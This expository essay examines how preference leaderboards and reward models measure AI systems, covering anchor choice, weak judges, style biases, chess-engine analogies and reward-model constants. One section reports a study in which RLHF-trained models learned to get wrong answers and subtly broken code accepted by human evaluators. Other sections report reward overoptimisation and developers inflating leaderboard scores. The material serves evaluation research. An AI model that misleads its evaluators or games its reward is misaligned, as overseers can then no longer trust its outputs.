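In some automated tests, the anchor sets the level of the scale and is also the opponent in every comparison. Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from Arena and a language model as the judge. In the version described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of one fixed model, GPT-4-0314, and never compares two of the other models directly. Ranking 22 models this way takes 21 sets of comparisons instead of the 231 that a full tournament requires.

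Researchers tested this design in 2026 by trying 22 anchors on a newer version, Arena-Hard-v2.0, with over 850,000 comparisons. A poor anchor greatly reduced the agreement with human rankings, and the strongest and weakest models made poor anchors. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. On Arena-Hard's own leaderboard, a different judge can reduce Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and move it from second place to eighth.

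Very strong and very weak anchors separate models poorly because every model gets nearly the same result against them. Suppose two models are 50 points apart. Against an anchor as good as the weaker model, they should score 50% and 57%, a difference of about 36 wins in 500. Against an anchor 600 points above the weaker model, they should score 3.1% and 4.0%, a difference of five wins. Random variation is smaller at such low scores, but the tester still needs about seven times as many prompts to separate the two models equally well.

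Mistakes by the judge add to the problem. If the judge picks the wrong answer 3% of the time, the weaker model beats the strong anchor about as often through those mistakes as by giving a better answer. The researchers also found that the usual number of prompts is too small for pairwise tests of this kind. In the example, even with the well-matched anchor, a 50-point difference between models is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold.

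LLaMA-13B would be a bad anchor for Arena-Hard. It could serve as the anchor on Arena's main leaderboard because current models get their ratings from battles with one another, and LLaMA-13B only set the constant added to every rating.

### Extrapolating scores over time

Forecasters who extend a trend in Arena scores often use a straight line,

$$S(t) = S_0 + b\,t$$

where $S(t)$ is the best score at time $t$ and $b$ is the gain per year. The line assumes that the zero point stays where it is, that a point represents the same advantage in every year, and that voters go on judging in the same way on similar prompts. It also implies a definite prediction about battles. With a gain of 160 points a year, each year's best model should score 72% against the best model of the year before, indefinitely.

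In early September 2023, the leading model, GPT-4, had a score of 1193, according to a leaderboard table stored on Hugging Face (2023). On 22 June 2025, the top score was 1480, according to Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the board. At that average rate of 160 points a year, the top score would have reached 1582 on 11 February 2026. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026) lists 1505 for that date, 77 points lower, with a margin of error of 10. The top score had risen at a rate of only 39 points a year since June 2025.

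The June 2025 table ranks models separately with a correction for style, which suggests that its main scores were uncorrected. In July, Arena introduced reweighting and stricter removal of repeated prompts, and by late August it used the style-corrected scores by default. Each of these changes can alter the gaps between models, including the gap between the anchor and the top model, so the scores don't establish that AI progress slowed to a quarter of its former pace. The earlier switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry seems to have disrupted the scale less, since GPT-3.5-turbo scored 1118 in September 2023 and its June version scored 1112 in December.

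Comparing models within a single edition avoids any change in the constant or the method. In the February 2026 edition, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 1486 and the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 has 1505. Arena added them to the leaderboard 83 days apart, so the top rating rose by 19 points in that time, or about 84 points a year. Given the margins of error, the yearly rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 130. This is a poor basis for a forecast too, but the lower end of the range is close to the rate of 39 and the upper end isn't far below the original 160.

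Even within one edition, a change in the mix of prompts can look like progress. Suppose a new model leads an old one by 40 points on English prompts and by 100 on all others. Its overall lead would be 54 points with the language shares of April 2023 and 66 with those of January 2025, although neither model has changed. Forecasters can remove this effect by giving each language and type of task a fixed weight, if both models have enough votes in each.

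The scale also depends on how voters record close calls. If one model wins 45% of battles, loses 30% and ties 25%, it leads by 52 points. Without the ties, the same wins and losses give it a lead of 70. In May 2026 Arena began to include votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. Users must pick a winner or skip the vote, so these battles produce no ties. They also contain more long prompts, hard prompts and coding. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly, but a forecaster who compares scores from before and after that month should still check how far the models in both editions have moved.

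The companies being rated can also raise their own scores. Arena lets them test several unreleased versions and publish only one, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Picking the version with the highest score selects partly for luck. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It now marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

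Training on Arena's own data may have a larger effect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a small model with no Arena data in its final training beat a fixed opponent on 23.5% of Arena-Hard's prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of that training, it won 49.9%, a gain equivalent to about 205 rating points. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these comparisons, so they were no evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on Arena's kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

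Arena could measure progress more reliably by putting an old model with downloadable weights back into battles against the current leader. Both would answer the same prompts for the same voters, and the result would not depend on the constant or the chain of retired models. As with chess engines, 300 to 900 decisive votes would give a standard error of 20 points for any gap up to 400 points. Repeating this every year with the same old model and a fixed mixture of prompts would show how much of the rise in scores came from better models. For a gap much wider than 400 points, Arena would need another model in between.

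## What ratings measure when the judge is weaker than both systems

Battles between an old model and the current leader would show how much more often voters prefer the leader, but not whether its answers are better. When both models know more about a subject than the person voting, that person can prefer the worse answer.

### A simple model of a weak judge

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose each system has a true quality $Q$, in the Elo points that a faultless judge's votes would give it. It also has a style value $V$, which covers everything visible that attracts votes without making an answer better, such as extra length or a confident tone. The judge's sensitivity $s$, between 0 and 1, is the share of a quality difference that affects the vote. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

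$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-L/400}}, \qquad L = s\,(Q_A - Q_B) + (V_A - V_B)$$

where $L$ is A's apparent lead, the only lead that the votes can measure. If A is 200 points better than B, the results are:

| Judge's sensitivity | B's advantage in style | A's apparent lead | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +200 | 76% |
| 1 | 50 | +150 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0 | +20 | 53% |
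| 0.1 | 50 | −30 | 46% |

In the last row, B wins about 54% of the votes even though its answers are much worse. B's advantage in style would barely have mattered to a judge who could see the full difference in quality. At a sensitivity of one tenth, 20 points of style cancel 200 points of quality.

More votes narrow the error bars around the wrong value. After 1,000 votes, the 95% range for A's lead runs from −52 to −8. After 100,000 votes, it runs from −32 to −28, and a reader of the leaderboard would have strong statistical grounds to believe that B is better.

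Checking the ratings against the votes won't reveal the mistake either, because the votes themselves contain it. Each system has a single apparent strength, $sQ + V$, so the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The ratings will correctly predict new votes from the same judges, rating leads will add up along chains of systems, and there will be no cycles.

An anchor moves A and B up or down together, so B stays 30 points ahead. Multiplying every gap by ten would widen B's lead to 300 points, because that lead includes B's advantage in style. It would correctly turn A's apparent lead of 20 points back into 200 if low sensitivity were the only problem. Nobody could tell from the votes, however, that the sensitivity is one tenth.

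Sensitivity may also fall as systems improve, because fewer voters can follow the differences between them. If each year's best model gains 160 points in true quality but voters notice only a quarter of the gain, the top score rises by 40 points. The slowdown in Arena's top score after June 2025 was about that size, so falling sensitivity could explain it, as could the changes in Arena's method.

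### Why weak judges may be good enough

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can check a completed grid, and a user who can't write a program can see whether it runs. Arena's voters also choose their own prompts, so many of them probably ask about work they know.

Arena has some evidence that its voters can judge answers to difficult prompts. In November 2025 it opened a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and reported larger gaps between models on them. If voters couldn't judge the answers to hard prompts, those gaps should be smaller. However, larger differences in style could also widen the gaps, and Arena selects these prompts by their depth and specificity, without testing whether the voter is an expert.

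Collecting more votes can also make up for low sensitivity. A 76% preference differs significantly from an even split, by the usual statistical threshold, after about 15 votes, and a 53% preference does after about 1,100. For an 80% chance of detecting the 53% preference, a tester needs about 2,200 votes, which large leaderboards can collect. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are each right slightly more often than not, and err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. With 1,001 such voters who are each right 53% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

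The voters don't even have to be free of bias. Some may like long answers and others short ones, and if these tastes cancel out across the electorate, the better system still wins more votes. The argument fails when the judges share their errors. If any two judges' errors on a pair of systems have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes carry only as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

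independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 1,100 votes to the equivalent of 92, and no number of further votes can raise the total above 100. That leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, too wide to detect a 53% preference.

### Weak engines judging world champions

Chess researchers argued about whether a weaker judge can rank stronger players in 2006, after Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to rank fourteen world champions. They ranked the players by the average difference between Crafty's evaluation of the champion's move and its evaluation of the move it preferred. Crafty's rating was only about 2620. ChessBase's *Computers choose* acknowledges that Crafty may have been weaker than at least some of the champions, but argues that small errors cancel out over more than 37,000 positions.

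Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measures how much a player resembles Crafty. Crafty would come top by definition, and engines rated above 2700 would tend to rank in reverse order of strength, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. Riis also gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty had marked down, including a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short. Crafty rated that move more than two pawns worse than its own choice and didn't place it among its twenty best moves.

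In a reply published with Riis's article, Bratko and Guid worked out what a fallible judge would report if its mistakes were independent of the players'. Suppose every position has one best move and $n$ inferior ones. If a player finds the best move with probability $p$ and the engine finds it with probability $p_c$, they choose the same move with probability

$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

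With ten inferior moves and an engine that is right 70% of the time, players who find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions get scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The scores are too low and too close together, but their order is correct. The third player gains no advantage from being exactly as accurate as the engine. By this formula, the order stays correct as long as the engine does better than picking one of the eleven moves at random.

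Shared mistakes change the result. Suppose the third player makes the same mistake as the engine in half of the positions where the engine is wrong, or 15% of all positions. The player also makes mistakes in another 15% of positions, where the engine is right. The two then agree on the best move in 55% of positions and on the same wrong move in 15%, so the weakest player scores 70%, ahead of the best player's 63.3%.

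Experiments can test whether Crafty's mistakes are shared in this way. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with shallower searches and with stronger engines. Crafty ranked José Raúl Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz in the same order even when it searched only a few moves ahead. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of search depth and random sample. Three stronger engines also ranked these players in the same order.

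The order was less stable among players with similar scores. Crafty rated Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while the much stronger Rybka 3 rated Kasparov higher at almost every depth. Bobby Fischer also did significantly better with Rybka. Guid and Bratko conclude that an engine's style can affect the ranking to a limited extent. These results support using weak judges when the differences are large, but the leading systems on a preference leaderboard are often close together.

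*Chess Performance Benchmarking* warns that a quiet player is likely to score better by this measure than a tactician who steers the game into difficult positions. Rybka could have the same bias, so its agreement with Crafty doesn't prove that both are right. Most of these champions also never met at their best, so game results can't settle the order.

### Weak players judging stronger advice

In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions, choosing from four possible answers for each. Engine evaluations served as the correct answers. The higher-rated half of the players were right 41.8% of the time and the lower-rated half 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

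The players then saw an adviser's evaluations and could change their own. One adviser, a master rated 2335 and stronger than any of the players, was right on 75% of the positions. The other, a casual player, was right on 15%. When the players weren't told which adviser they had, the researchers found no evidence that the players could distinguish good advice from bad.

Knowing the adviser's identity made a clear difference, however. Among the higher-rated players whose first answer differed from the advice, 79.7% kept their answer when the adviser was unknown, but only 52.5% did when they knew it was the master. They trusted the master's high rating more than their own reading of the advice. Judges in a blind vote can't rely on a rating in this way because they don't know which systems they are comparing.

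The test was also harsh because the players saw evaluations without reasons and had only four minutes to reconsider ten positions. A leaderboard voter can read a full answer and sometimes test it. An experiment closer to leaderboard voting would show club players the moves of two unnamed engines and ask which engine is stronger. A long match between the engines would establish the correct answer, so researchers could measure the judges' sensitivity and whether it falls when both engines improve.

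### Does judging require knowing the answer?

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared how well AI models solve problems with how well they judge other models' answers to those problems. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. When the researchers gave the models the correct answers, their accuracy as judges rose to about 95%, regardless of their own ability. The main difficulty in judging was therefore knowing the correct answer.

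The models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve. Training one model to work out its own solution before giving a verdict helped raise its average judging accuracy from 67.0% to 72.7%. People may differ from models here, but a voter who skims two long answers could easily misjudge a problem they could solve.

A judge that has a wrong solution in mind may judge worse than one that has no solution. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined cases where an AI judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. In these cases, judges that were better at the task overall tended to prefer their own wrong answer more often. This resembles Riis's objection to Crafty, since the judge rewards an answer for matching its own mistake.

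### Experts, crowds and pooled verdicts

Pooling lay judgements doesn't reliably produce expert ones. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared experts' ratings of text summaries with the median rating from crowd workers. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied, and a median can't remove a habit that most of the raters share.

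This measure also falls when one group scores higher than the other overall. If experts usually give 5 and the crowd usually gives 4, agreement can be negative even though the crowd hasn't reversed the order of the summaries. Asking which of two summaries is better would remove that difference, so pairwise votes may do better than these ratings suggest. But a crowd that gives nearly everything the same score may have little opinion about quality for pairwise votes to reveal.

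Pooling was more successful in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). When 174 junior researchers judged management research, they were right 31.7% of the time on average. Their combined vote was right on 40.8% of the 103 articles where one answer had a clear plurality. That is slightly better than the 48 senior experts, who averaged 36.2% individually, though the comparison leaves out articles on which the juniors were more divided. Most of the combined verdicts were still wrong, which suggests that the juniors shared many errors or that each article had too few votes.

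Experts don't always agree with one another either. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of research reports produced by AI. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and each expert independently found it with probability $p$, then

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.58$$

and $p$ would be 70%. A majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time. But agreement can also come from shared taste, and the same 58% could arise among experts who were right only half the time. Agreement between judges shows how consistent they are, and only an outside check can show how accurate they are.

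Pooled AI judges have the same weakness. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared rankings by AI judges with those by clinical specialists. Two of the individual judges had average correlations of 0.467 and 0.267 with the specialists, compared with −0.067 for a pooled panel of AI judges.

Judges may also agree on the order of systems but disagree about the gaps between them. In *EuroExec* (2026), human evaluators and an AI judge ranked six models in the same order on business decision tasks, but the gap between first and last on the five-point rubric was 1.10 points for the humans and 1.82 for the AI. Their sensitivities may differ, or one of them may use more of the scale, and in either case a one-point gap doesn't represent the same difference in quality for both.

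A case in *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI systems on data analysis, shows how style can compete with substance. Of two reports on survival times, a human voter preferred the one with better charts, while all three AI judges chose the other. Two of the judges praised how that report handled subjects whose outcomes were still unknown, and that it didn't treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there was none. The AI judges could be wrong about which report was better, but a reader without statistical training could have noticed the charts much more easily than the reasoning.

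### Answers that have adapted to the judge

So far, the systems' errors have been unrelated to the judges' weaknesses. But developers also train models on human preferences, which can favour errors that judges miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people check answers from small models before and after such training.

The researchers recruited 35 people to check answers about long passages of text, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to check code, with ten minutes for each program. They sampled 250 questions for each task. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could count how often the evaluators accepted a wrong one:

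| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests imitating human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. On a leaderboard, that higher approval would have raised the trained models' ratings. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

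The programming result weakens the argument that users can judge code by running it. The students could run the programs and write their own test cases. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so the students had to depend more on their tests.

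Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than training in general. But the models had only about seven billion parameters and date from 2023, and the judges worked under short time limits, so the percentages don't carry over to today's systems or to experts with much more time.

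Later work has found related effects without repeating the human experiment. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors when checking its work. After preference training it was more accurate, but it flagged only about 45% of the errors it still made. A voter who relies on a model to flag its own errors would be warned about a smaller share of them. The overview in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) lists other features that raters reward, including length, bold text, lists and agreement with the user's opinions.

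### Which biases a statistical correction can remove

Arena can correct for some of these features because it records the answers along with the votes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, who collected 20,832 votes on answers to scientific questions, write out the usual method. Alongside the ratings, the batch fit estimates how much each measured feature affects the vote. With one feature, A's apparent lead becomes

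$$L = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)$$

where $\beta$ is a system's corrected rating, $z$ is the feature, such as the length of the answer, and $\gamma$ is the feature's effect. If voters pick A more often when its answer happens to be longer than usual, the fit attributes the difference to length instead of to A. The leaderboard then shows only the $\beta$ values.

In May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats, it found two more biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured a model from the same company as the model that had given the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating fit. If two equally good models meet many times and the one that shares a company with the earlier model wins 55% of the votes, the fit can attribute the resulting 35-point gap to the shared company and leave the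 models' ratings equal.

A preference for one side of the screen does little harm if each model appears equally often on both sides. The company effect is more serious because it favors companies whose models people already use in those chats.

Another approach is to remove the feature before anyone votes. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another model clean up any remaining formatting. This works for bold type and bullet points, but not for a confident argument, which is harder to separate from the answer.

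Either kind of correction needs a feature that somebody has thought of and can measure. Suppose B's 50-point advantage in style consists of 20 points for length and 30 for a confident tone. Correcting for length reduces B's apparent lead from 30 points to 10, so the weaker system is still ahead. The voters may not know that the tone influenced them, so asking them for reasons might not reveal it.

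Even a measured feature can be impossible to separate from the rating. If each system always writes with the same degree of confidence $z_i$, then for any number $d$

$$\beta_i + \gamma z_i = (\beta_i - d z_i) + (\gamma + d)\,z_i$$

The fit can move any amount of a system's strength between its rating and its style without changing any predictions. Setting the division therefore requires information from outside the votes, as does setting the missing constant. Length is easier to correct for because the same system writes long answers to some prompts and short ones to others.

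Features such as length can also be part of an answer's quality. A proof may be longer because it covers a case that the other one missed, and a correction that treats all extra length as padding would penalise it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found a similar problem with AI judges that seemed to favour their own answers. Allowing for the judges' quality reduced the measured favouritism by an average of 98.76% on a set of mathematics problems. Most of the apparent bias there was ordinary error, which needs a different remedy.

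A correction estimated for one kind of task or judge may not suit another. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search results differently from votes in ordinary chat, and it returned to the uncorrected model for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more flattering version of an answer only about half the time, while AI evaluators chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. A flattery correction based on the AI evaluators would be far too strong for those people.

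Even a complete correction for style doesn't restore the judge's sensitivity. In the opening example, it would remove B's 50-point style advantage and put A ahead by 20 points, which is the right order but only a tenth of the true gap. Estimating the judge's sensitivity requires comparisons where the better answer is known independently of the votes.

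## What pairwise training leaves undetermined in a reward model

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers train a reward model on the judge's ratings, because they then use the reward model's scores to train other models. Developers fit a reward model in a similar way to a leaderboard, but instead of estimating one number for each system, they train a neural network that computes a score for any response to any prompt.

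### One missing constant per prompt

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For each comparison, in which the judge preferred $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives the usual training loss as

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score gap into the Bradley–Terry chance that the judge prefers $y^+$. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response is 2 ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 behind. Minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the sum in a batch fit. The scores use a natural-log scale, so a gap of 1 corresponds to 174 Elo points and a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response.

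Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so

$$\big[r(x,y^+) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y^-) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

and the loss does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. A connected pool of chess engines has one missing constant, but a reward model trained on 100,000 prompts has 100,000 of them. Each prompt is a separate pool, because judges never compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another.

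Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 76% of the time on a maths question, and poem C to poem D 64% of the time on a request for verse. The best-fitting score gaps are 1.15 and 0.58. All three rows of this table have the same loss:

| Constant added to the poems | A | B | C | D | Best two of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | A and C |
| +3 | 1.15 | 0 | 3.58 | 3 | C and D |
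| −3 | 1.15 | 0 | −2.42 | −3 | A and B |

A rating program would have no basis for choosing between the rows. A neural network still ends up with one row, because the same weights compute the scores for both prompts. If training on judges' preferences between poems makes it score clear writing higher, its scores for maths answers change too. The constants therefore aren't arbitrary, but no comparison tests them.

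*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that on HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores but practically none of the variation in the human ratings. These differences can still be informative. On an older collection, HelpSteer, the researchers pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The selected responses averaged human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have given 2.83, and a perfect selection 3.73.

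### Where the constant cancels and where it matters

The missing constants are harmless when a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. They are also harmless in a common form of training that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, give its formula. If the responses in a group have scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the training signal for response $i$ is

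$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

A constant added to every score in the group cancels in the numerator and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit. Two responses with scores of 2.00 and 2.01 produce the same signals as two with scores of 0 and 4, so a difference that is probably noise can count as much as a large one. Cao and colleagues have a judge compare responses in pairs instead of scoring them singly. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and they discard the pairs on which the two verdicts disagree.

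Other training methods maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The unit of the scores does matter here, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

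The constants matter when a decision compares scores across prompts. In the example with the poems, a filter that keeps the highest-scoring half of the data could keep both poems or neither. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the other half, but 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in the newer collection, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

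Combining several reward models can also make the constants matter. They don't matter if the scores are added, because they sum to a single constant for each prompt. Models with more widely spread scores will still have more influence on the total. Some developers take the lowest score instead, to be cautious, and then the constants can change which answer wins. Suppose one reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the second answer wins. Adding 3 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 2 and 1, so the first answer wins.

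### Scoring responses from a later generation

Reward models face a second kind of isolation, between generations of the language model they help to train. Developers usually collect comparisons between the current model's responses, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model to score higher. The new responses gradually become unlike any that the judges compared, so the reward model scores them from their text alone, without comparisons of similar responses to support the scores.

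Training against the reward model also favors responses whose scores are too high. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. This kind of error reduces the gains from training but doesn't reverse them. True quality can fall, however, when a pattern from the old comparisons stops holding. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when the extra length is just padding.

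*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were well calibrated on familiar responses, predicting people's preferences about as often as their score gaps implied. The models were less accurate at picking the response people preferred when both responses had high scores. The researchers also split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second was lower.

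The first result is partly to be expected even from a sound reward model, since two good responses are often close in quality and people may also find them hard to separate. The split is better evidence of a fault, because both reward models scored the same responses and only one had guided the training. The split probably understates the problem, since the two halves came from the same people and the same kinds of responses, and the two reward models could therefore share errors.

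Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to improve a language model. To make scores from different reward models comparable, they used the starting language model as the anchor and set the average score of its responses to 0.

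They measured how far the language model had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares its response probabilities with those of the starting model. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula applies when the reward model picks the best of $n$ responses, and the second when reinforcement learning changes the language model. In each formula, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$.

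The first formula can be illustrated with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. For a choice among $n$ responses, KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 10 gives a true score of 0.90, and the best of 100 gives 1.18. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it held.

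*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth. The effect of collecting more comparisons is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they gave no explicit law for its effect.

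### Newer reward models and stronger systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that reward models still have trouble judging unfamiliar responses. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that they are less accurate on responses from models whose style differs from the reward models' training data. For instance, a reward model trained on the long responses of Qwen models may misjudge the fewer, more structured steps that Llama models write. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls generalisation to new prompts, responses and models "the central obstacle in reward modeling".

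*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested reward models on responses from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same system wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. On 291 pairs where the participant had a clear preference, a family of existing reward models chose the same answer as the participant 58.8% of the time on average. A language model acting as judge did so 59.6% of the time.

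The participants were not perfectly consistent either. When some of them judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first expressed a clear preference. If each choice independently matches a stable preference with the same probability, that probability is about 85%, and no predictor could be more accurate than that. The existing reward models scored far below this limit. A model trained on other participants' judgements of such pairs reached 72.8%, so part of the shortfall was avoidable. But the pairs differed mainly in their use of personal information, and the existing reward models chose the personalised answers too often. They failed on an unfamiliar kind of difference, and the same failure could occur with responses from weaker systems.

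Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model's errors matter most among the best responses. They derive this from the formula for the ideal trained model. If the starting model's responses have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ is 0.1, then 63% of the trained model's responses come from the top tenth of that range and less than 1% from the bottom half. A reward model can therefore misjudge most poor responses with little effect on the trained model, but it must rank the excellent ones correctly. The starting model rarely produces excellent responses, so comparisons between its outputs contain few of them.

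A judge can stay accurate while the model it trains changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 answers that a small language model gave during training against an answer key the judge had never seen. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, so the model had not learned to give answers that the judge overrated.

In a longer run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved strongly at first, then fell sharply when training continued far beyond that point, even though the reward kept rising. The reward came from a language model's responses to questions about the quality of each answer. The studies used different judges and tasks, so the length of training may not explain why their results differed. But a good result after 100 steps can't rule out a later drop in accuracy.

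### Scoring against a reference response

The most direct way to set a zero point for each prompt is to choose a reference response and subtract its score. Any constant for the prompt affects both scores equally and cancels. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, then take the logarithm of the chance that a response beats the reference:

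$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and used them to estimate the score that 85% of its responses fall below.

The transformed scores are also easier to combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw score leads both total 4.39, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. Adding the logarithms of the chances instead is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the two judgements are independent, the first response has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, and the second has a 45% chance.

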